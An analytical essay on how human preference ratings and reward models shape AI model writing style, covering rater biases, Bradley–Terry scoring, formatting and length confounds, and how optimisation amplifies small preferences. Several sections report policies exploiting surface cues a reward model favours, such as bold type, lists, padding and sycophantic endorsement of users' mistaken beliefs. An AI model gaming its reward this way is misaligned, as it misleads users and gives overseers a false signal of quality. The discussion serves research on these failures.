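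Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer answers with factual errors to short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd workers' ratings support this only weakly for grammar, since 10 points separate the answers with major errors from the ungrammatical ones. The experts rated the ungrammatical answers 216 points higher than those with major errors. Length also affects content here, because an answer with half the words usually leaves out some advice, which a rater may reasonably want.

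Having raters score accuracy separately did little to help. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to do this, short, correct answers earned 963 points and short answers with major errors earned 955. The workers knew they were supposed to consider accuracy but seldom checked it. OpenAI's criteria for its final InstructGPT evaluations put truthfulness first, but such criteria can work only if raters detect the errors.

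A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, in simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts for errors themselves.

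The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the writing became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer, even though the workers had been asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each tone. They found errors in 24.6% of the assertive texts (about 14) and 20.3% of the texts written with no tone instruction (about 12). That difference could easily be chance, but the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive texts.

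Hosking and colleagues also found that overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Raters may like confident writing, or they may describe good writing as confident. The hidden instructions don't show which is true, because they also changed the content. When Cohere's Command 52B model was asked how to make sloe gin and told to be assertive, it gave a recipe. When told to be cautious, it said it knew little about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin, so a rater could have preferred the recipe because it answered the question.

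A rater's impression of one quality can affect their scores for others. In a separate check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some texts that a model had written for different prompts. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

The researchers offer some evidence that preference training leads models to adopt raters' preference for confident prose. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which had gone through RLHF, wrote more assertively than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways. Command 52B had also been trained on preference scores, though not through RLHF.

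### Whose taste the ratings record

Crowd workers differ from experts in these studies, and contractors may differ from an assistant's users. In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian that the models' use of "delve" came from the English of the people who train them. If the word is common in the business English of countries such as Nigeria, and developers hire many contractors there, those contractors could have passed it on to the models.

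Juzek and Ward checked this idea in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no variety of English in which their 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the sample for most countries contains about a million words and could miss a real regional habit of using a rare word. "Delve", for example, occurs about 1.2 times per million words on Wikipedia.

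Their rating experiments don't settle the question either. In 2024 they recruited only people in India. In 2025 most participants were African, but the researchers had removed "delve" from the abstracts and had no comparison group from elsewhere. To test Hern's suggestion, they would need to show Nigerian raters and British or American raters the same pairs, with "delve" left in. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the word reached the models through ratings, since contractors also write example answers.

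Who does the rating also matters. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's small survey were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American, so a habit specific to West Africa probably doesn't explain that project's prose, though later projects may have differed.

Raters' age might explain more. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, and raters tend to be young, as OpenAI's were. Juzek and Ward suggest that models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary and spread it faster than usual. If so, young raters in London or Chicago should like the same words as young raters in Lagos, and older raters should like them less. Researchers could test this without access to a developer's data, but Juzek and Ward leave it to future research.

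Their other explanation is that raters read in a hurry. A rater skimming an unfamiliar text may take a word such as "intricate" as a sign that the author knows the subject. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek made the related point that people used to assume too readily that polished writing had good content.

Wu and Aji's results fit this account, since their crowd workers rarely caught even major errors. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before answering, but most people need closer to a minute to read two 100-word answers. Juzek and Ward excluded people who answered far too quickly to have read the abstracts. If haste creates the preference for certain words, this may have removed the participants who would have shown it most strongly. The simplest test would be to give some raters more time than others,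 but none of these experiments did so.

Stress could itself affect what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work may push many raters' preferences in the same direction, so that collecting more ratings would not average out the effect. They describe how researchers could look for this effect but present no results.

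### Lay readers and trained writers

Training in writing changes people's judgement of prose more clearly than any of these factors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the new passage, so the human and AI passages had closely matched content.

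The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared the passages without knowing which came from AI. The writers never judged their own passages. On writing quality, the writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the readers about 57%. The corresponding odds ratios in favour of AI, 0.13 and 1.82, look more extreme because they divide the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, which squares the ordinary odds.

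The general readers also agreed with one another much less than the trained writers did. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across thousands of choices, though, the general readers still leaned towards the AI passages.

The trained writers were less likely to choose a passage that AI-detection software had marked as probably machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this tendency. General readers did not mind such passages. However, the trained writers were judging work by fellow students of creative writing, so they may have favoured prose that followed the conventions they had all learned.

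Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. The detection software flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. This time the trained writers chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The trained writers had objected mainly to the assistants' usual style, which fine-tuning on the books had largely removed.

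Readers of stories by other writers and models were similarly divided. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five datasets in which 101 critics, students and lay readers had judged 1,471 stories, and estimated which features of a text mattered to each person. The readers fell into two groups. Those in the first were mostly non-experts and cared about readability and rich language, while those in the second were mostly experts and cared more about how a story developed its theme and varied its rhetoric. This helps explain why some studies find that AI writes better fiction than people and others find the opposite.

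If a developer hired general readers to rate the passages from ordinary GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, they would mostly reward the assistants' existing style, while the trained writers would mostly penalise it. The difference may be smaller for everyday answers, since a novelist who objects to a cliché in a short story might not mind one in an explanation of why bread goes stale.

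## How a reward model learns style from ratings

Developers turn raters' choices into scores by training a reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Its arithmetic shows how a reward model can come to favour a style that raters like slightly or don't like at all.

### From choices to scores

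In the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is 1 point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead wins about 95%. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these win rates, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

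To train the reward model, the developer has it score both answers in each preference pair and then computes a loss, which is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability:

Loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

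In a simplified reward model, a list adds a fixed weight to an answer's score. Training on a pair raises the weight if only the chosen answer has a list and lowers it if only the rejected answer has one. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model had given to the rejected answer, so the labels it predicted worst change the weight most. The weight settles when the increases and decreases cancel out, which happens when the model predicts that lists win as often as they do in the data. The calculation doesn't use the raters' reasons. If lists win more often than they lose, and nothing else in the model accounts for it, the weight ends up positive.

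A real reward model is a neural network with no separate weight for lists, but training it reduces the same loss. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly says that if many preferred answers are detailed or polite, the model may reward these traits everywhere, including in answers where they don't matter.

Juzek and Ward's experiment with abstracts supplies a number to work through. People there chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. If the two abstracts in each pair were otherwise equal, the fitted gap between their scores would be:

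- ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476) ≈ 0.096

The words would add about a tenth of a point to the reward. Given the uncertainty in that experiment, the true gap could be from about −0.04 to 0.22. Learning a gap of 0.096 reduces the average loss on such pairs only from 0.6931 to 0.6920, and a developer would need roughly 1,700 independent pairs before a 52.4% win rate was two standard errors from 50%. Large developers have far more pairs than that. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used about 2.9 million to train the reward models for Llama 2. Few of those can have been so closely matched, however.

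People chose the wordier abstract in about 52 of 100 comparisons. A reward model that has learned this gap of a tenth of a point, and rates the two abstracts equal in every other way, will score the wordier one higher in all 100, because its scores do not vary from one reading to the next. Researchers often measure a reward model's preference by counting how often it scores one version higher, so their percentages can look much more extreme than people's even when the model has learned people's preference exactly.

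### When better answers are also longer

In ordinary preference data, the two answers in a pair differ in many ways at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 pairs each have one answer with bullets and one without. Raters judge only content, and they choose the answer with better content 80% of the time. Whoever wrote the answers tended to use bullets when they had more to say, so the bulleted answer has the better content in 700 of the pairs.

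- Bulleted answer better: 700 pairs, of which it wins 560
- Bulleted answer worse: 300 pairs, of which it wins 60
- Total: the bulleted answer wins 620 of 1,000

A reward model that could detect only bullets would fit a gap of ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38), or about 0.49. This is five times the gap for the overused words, even though the raters have no preference for bullets. If the model could also measure the quality of the content perfectly, it would fit a gap of 1.39 for content and zero for bullets.

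Real reward models fall between these extremes, so the harm a confound does depends on how hard the real quality is to detect. Any model can detect a bullet point, but judging a claim about recrystallising starch requires some chemistry. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the example of mathematics, where a reward model has difficulty learning whether a solution is correct and relies instead on how detailed it is.

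Length is the most familiar confound. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. These averages can't show whether visitors liked length itself or the longer answers contained more of what they wanted.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain that many different scoring rules can fit the same choices equally well, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look identical to one that raters value. They also note that features such as length carry some information about quality. A reward model that uses them often predicts its training labels correctly. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reward models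 trained on one widely used dataset exploit surface cues that do predict the chosen answer in that dataset. The error appears only when the model scores answers whose quality doesn't match the cue.

DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same problem. It minimises the same kind of loss, but scores an answer by the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by β. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that differences in length gave DPO a trivial shortcut in pairs written by Qwen and Gemma models. On school mathematics problems, stylistic features such as bold type also accounted for most of the variation between different models' answers. The paper does not show that these features caused the poor results it reports, since that would have required changing them during training.

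### Where reward models and people disagree

To learn which features a reward model has picked up, researchers need pairs that differ in one feature at a time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features:

- length
- structure, which here means lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, or many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

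The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. In their example for jargon, the plain answer is that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the version with jargon refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

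Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were crowd workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI tasks. The questions about vagueness concerned research on language technology, so three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing, judged those pairs.

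On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The published agreement rates imply that individual judges disagreed with the majority of their own group of three in about 22% of judgements, after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits. The reward models were therefore closer to random guessing than to a typical judge, although a judge from outside the group would disagree more than 22% of the time, because their own vote would not count towards the majority.

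The average hides large differences between features. Reward models and people both preferred the version with more structure in about nine pairs out of ten, and they disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs. If the judges chose independently, each would have to pick the structured version about 80% of the time to produce majorities like these. That corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, roughly 14 times the gap for overused words.

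The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, but the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. They were close to neutral on jargon, scoring the jargon-heavy answer higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. The gap arose mainly because the reward models had not learned people's dislike of jargon, rather than because they had learned to favor it. They also disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who were split about evenly, but general-purpose assistants acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

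Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the choices. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, which is true of the sizes of the correlations but omits their opposite signs. A reward model's fixed scores could make its correlation larger than people's, as with the overused words, but could not turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

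### What this does to the simple account

The simplest explanation of assistants' style, that models copied what raters liked, can explain their use of lists but not their length or vagueness, which these reward models favoured and these judges did not.

The training data explain part of the mismatch. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of about 0.64 and 0.18. Jargon looks like a typical confound. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany expert knowledge, so answers that contain them are preferred slightly more than half the time. When GPT-4o adds the terms without adding knowledge, people reject them, but little in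 the reward model's training would lead it to do the same.

Length is harder to explain in this way. It had about the same correlation with the labels in those 2,500 pairs as with people's choices among the rewritten answers, so the reward models had no obvious surplus of long winning answers to learn from. The preference may have come from the language model each reward model was built on, or length may matter only in combination with other features, but the study tests neither possibility. The rewritten answers were also unusual because GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which tends to produce padding. A reader who rejects padding might still welcome a longer answer with more content.

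The labels themselves present a larger difficulty. Bharadwaj and colleagues refer to the preferred answers in the training data as chosen by humans, but most were not. Liu and colleagues, who assembled the dataset, list the source of every label in the version they describe:

| Who or what labelled the pairs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
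| People, on safety | 6,709 | 8% |
| People, on helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% |

The reward models were trained on version 0.2 of this dataset, which may differ slightly from the version described here. For the safety pairs, Liu and colleagues preferred a refusal if the request was harmful and compliance if it was harmless, so nobody compared the quality of the two answers. Only the helpfulness pairs, from a successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer, reflect people's scores for ordinary answers.

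So the study is good evidence that widely used reward models can score style differently than people do, but weak evidence that this happens because training distorts paid raters' choices. The difference could equally come from one reward model's scoring patterns being passed on to the next. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to train a reward model only on labels from people and then have the same people judge the rewritten pairs.

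### Repair with added pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the unwanted preferences by adding training pairs. They looked for existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. In the new pair, the answer with the feature always loses. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary ones, were enough to change the models' scores noticeably. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

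| Feature | Change in how often models favour the altered answer | Change in conflict with people | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the falls in conflict for vagueness and jargon are unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals may be wider than necessary because they treat the scores before and after the repair as unrelated samples, though both come from the same pairs. The models' average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

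The slight rise for structure makes sense given how the repair works. The rejected answer was already the worse one before GPT-4o altered it, so the new pairs add an opposite confound, linking lists to worse answers, without showing that lists are bad in themselves. This helps when the reward model overvalues a feature, but people liked the structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so training the models against lists made them agree less with people. Other repairs reweight the existing pairs, as *Patterning in Practice* does, or adjust the model when it scores an answer, as in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

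### Lists, bold type and a few hundred pairs

If several hundred pairs can weaken a preference, a similar number might create one. Zhang and colleagues tested this for formatting, after first measuring the preferences that existing models already had. They collected answers containing bold type, lists, emojis and other patterns, then removed the pattern from a copy of each, which gave 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows how often four judges preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half:

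| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

ArmoRM, which supplied most of the labels in Liu and colleagues' dataset, scored bold type higher 98% of the time but was neutral about lists. The 98% figure shows that the bonus for bold was consistent, but not that it was large. FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model, and OffsetBias is the same model after extra training against several other biases. That training reduced its preference for bold type but increased its preference for lists. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit another.

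The evidence about people is weaker because Zhang and colleagues did not show them the matched pairs. In the Chatbot Arena votes, preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and to open with a phrase such as "Sure". GPT-4's judgments mostly favoured these features more strongly and, unlike people's votes, also favoured emojis and links.

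In one of their examples, formatting overturned GPT-4's judgement about content. GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon, and preferred the one with more formal notation. When the researchers put the other answer's headings and key terms in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. They selected this example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

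For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and deleted those containing the pattern they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. After training a reward model on each mixture, they tested it on the 200 matched pairs:

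| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Added list pairs: list version wins | Added bold pairs: bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% was about 100 pairs or fewer, and 0.70% was about 500 or fewer. About 100 pairs or fewer were therefore enough to shift the reward model from no preference to a clear preference for lists.

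The Bradley–Terry loss explains why so few pairs were enough. The pattern won every added pair, and a feature that always wins has no finite best score gap, because ln(1 ÷ 0) is infinite. The loss keeps falling as the bonus grows, so the bonus keeps growing until training ends. The two answers in each added pair were identical apart from the pattern, so nothing else could account for the label, and the pattern never lost in the rest of the data. Contractors' ratings are rarely so uniform, since lists lose many comparisons and the answers in nearly every pair also differ in content. The experiment shows that a small but perfectly consistent signal can shape a reward model, but it does not measure how much of that kind of signal contractors supply. The closest equivalent would be a strict formatting rule in the rating criteria, applied to otherwise equal answers.

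Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the bonus would affect a language model's answers. The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which answers are selected but doesn't train the language model. With a reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs, the share of selected answers containing bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The shares also rose with the reward model trained without added pairs, though usually by less.

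Training on the scores had a larger effect. The researchers started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B that hardly ever used bold type. In offline DPO, the reward model labelled one batch of the model's answers and training used that batch throughout. In online DPO, the partly trained model wrote new answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model labelled those:

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
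|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| After offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| After online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The reward model in this test had trained on 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, so the added data came to about 2%, rather than the "less than 1%" stated in the paper's abstract. The added pairs may not have been needed either. Zhang and colleagues also measured a model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with online DPO, but using a reward model trained on a larger collection of existing preference data. That model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, at least as much as the model trained with the added pairs, and lists in 48.7%.

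### Competent prose against good prose

Reward models clearly respond to formatting. It is harder to test whether they also give higher scores to better writing, because the better-written answer in a pair is often more accurate too. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative and practical texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in each pair were meant to be free of errors and similar in length.

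Twenty language models wrote the texts in response to requests such as one for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work fit for publication, and a 2 meant competent but predictable work. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

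Four reward models of the type discussed here, which give a whole answer one score, picked the answer annotators preferred 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, where the worse answer often contains an error or is unsafe. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective faults.

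The average of the four models needs careful interpretation. One of them, RM-Mistral-7B, chose correctly in 62.6% of the English pairs, far above chance for 1,200 pairs. Another, Nvidia's AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so it wouldn't be expected to judge poems well. Its English results also match those of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out one of the two duplicate averages raises the mean only to 53.5%.

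The preferred English texts were also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the rejected ones, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A reward model that simply favoured longer texts would probably have beaten chance, which makes the low score more puzzling and means these models weren't rewarding length alone in stories and speeches.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varied by genre, with individual models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8% across categories. Among the four reward models, both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one eleventh. If there were only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems, the lowest score represents two correct choices and the highest represents nine.

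Reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose did better. The three that Ying and colleagues tested averaged about 65% accuracy over both languages. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of this kind of model as 81.8%, which is the best one's score in English. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the better results, because general-purpose models with reasoning abilities judged no better than those without, and the 14 general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%.

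The training data may be a simpler explanation for at least two of the weak results. Both Skywork models in the test come from Liu and colleagues, who break down by task the 59,539 pairs that ArmoRM labelled. Half of those pairs are mathematics and 1.3% are creative writing. Each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers, so few pairs compared two competent texts of similar quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse distinctions, such as format, and miss subtle ones.

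More creative writing in the data would help only if the labels reflected a consistent taste. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, for example, hardly agreed with one another. A reward model trained on such readers' choices could learn little about prose quality beyond the preferences they happen to share. Even if it predicted their choices as well as possible, it could still fail a test labeled by trained annotators.

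For creative writing, a high score from one of these reward models is weak evidence that the prose is good. A policy trained on such scores gains little by turning a competent story into an excellent one. It can still gain from any feature the reward model scores consistently, and bold type and lists are much easier to add than better sentences.

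## How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A reward model that has learned raters' slight preference for overused words might add 0.096 to the score of an abstract that contains them. That difference corresponds to raters choosing such abstracts 52.4% of the time. A policy trained on these scores can come to use the words several times as often as it did before training, depending largely on β, the weight of the KL penalty.

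### The best policy under a KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, the developer trains the policy to increase its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. For each prompt, a single policy achieves the best trade-off:

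P(answer) = P₀(answer) × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

P₀ is the starting model's probability, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. In theory DPO has the same optimum.

Now take two answers that differ only in one feature, which adds d to the reward. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z and everything the two rewards have in common:

P(with) ÷ P(without) = [P₀(with) ÷ P₀(without)] × e^(d ÷ β)

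If the feature adds the same d to every answer and has no connection with the rest of the reward, the factor e^(d ÷ β) also applies to the odds of the feature across all answers. Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers have the feature, which is odds of 5 to 95, and that d is 0.096:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 5% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 5.5% |
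| 0.1 | 2.61 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 6.82 | 26% |

With β = 1, the factor of 1.10 equals the raters' odds of choosing the wordier abstract, 52.4 to 47.6. With β = 0.05, the factor is 1.10 to the power of 20. Lowering β compounds the raters' preference much as adding years compounds interest.

Optimisation also enlarges uncertainty about the preference. Juzek and Ward's data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.22. With β = 0.05, the feature could end up in anywhere from 2% to 81% of answers, so we can't predict the finished model's habits from an experiment that barely distinguishes raters' preference from indifference.

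The formula can produce increases as large as those found in Llama's vocabulary. The instruct model used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model did. A rare word's share grows by almost the full factor, so a gap of 0.096 would need a β of about 0.03 to produce that increase. This is only a plausibility check, because the raters compared abstracts that differed in several such words at once, so the gap for any one word is probably smaller, and Meta's other training stages may have contributed.

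The same arithmetic applies to a preference that comes from the raters' circumstances. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reason that the pooled preference moves by f × δ, where f is the fraction of ratings from people in an altered state, such as distress, and δ is how much that state changes their chance of choosing an answer. If f were 30% and δ were 10 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47. With β = 0.05, a feature that started in 5% of answers would then reach about 37%. Nobody has measured how large such shifts are in real projects.

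### Where the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes that the feature is independent of the rest of the reward, that training reaches the optimum and that the reward has a fixed scale.

Independence often fails because a feature accompanies other things that affect the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule that doesn't need this assumption. At the optimum, a feature becomes more common if the average of e^(reward ÷ β) is higher among the starting model's answers that have the feature than among those that don't. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the quantity here.)

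That average can behave very differently from the average reward. Suppose that all plain answers score 0, while 90% of bulleted answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5. Bulleted answers score slightly worse on average, at −0.04. With β = 1, their share falls from 5% to 4.9%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 44%, because the policy moves towards the few high-scoring answers, which happen to have bullets. A policy can therefore acquire a habit that lowers the reward of most answers that have it.

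The starting model also matters under this rule, because the size of the change depends partly on the share of its answers with the feature multiplied by the share without it. If the starting model never uses a feature, or always does, that product is zero and the reward can't change how often the feature appears.

Training doesn't usually reach the optimum either. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and they can't adjust each answer's probability separately because all the probabilities depend on the same network parameters. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models and policies only approximate their theory, which assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation.

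Multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. Two reward models can therefore pick the same winner in every pair and still produce different policies if one spreads its scores more widely. Some developers rescale the scores before training. Dividing them by a standard deviation of 0.5 would double the gap in the worked example, so a β of 0.1 would act like 0.05 and the feature would appear in 26% of answers instead of 12%. Readers can tell little from a published β about how strongly a developer optimised a model unless they also know the scale of the scores.

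### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, can also enlarge a preference, without any β or further training. Suppose all answers to a prompt score the same except for a small bonus for a feature found in 5% of them. The selected answer will have the feature whenever at least one of the n answers does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^n. This is 19% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. A bonus of 0.001 gives the same probabilities as a larger one.

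The bonus matters much less when the answers also differ in other ways. If the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.096 raises the feature's share only to about 5.9% for n = 16 and 6.2% for n = 64. A small preference matters most when the answers are otherwise nearly equal, for example when they all explain stale bread correctly and differ only in wording.

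Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps predict how best-of-n changes sycophancy. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistaken belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n to a different model. As n grew, endorsement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the gaps predicted. The experiment does not show whether paid raters caused the gaps.

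### Length as a historical test

One of the first detailed tests of how much a policy gains from a single style feature was on length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using three sets of preference pairs. The labels came from people for WebGPT and from upvotes for technical questions on Stack Exchange. For RLCD, the dataset's makers had prompted a model to write a better and a worse answer for each pair.

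To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model:

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
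|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset labelled by people, 2% of the reward gain remained when answers of equal length were compared, and the rest came with longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which gave more overlap in length, 15% of the gain remained. This calculation does not show that all of the added text was padding.

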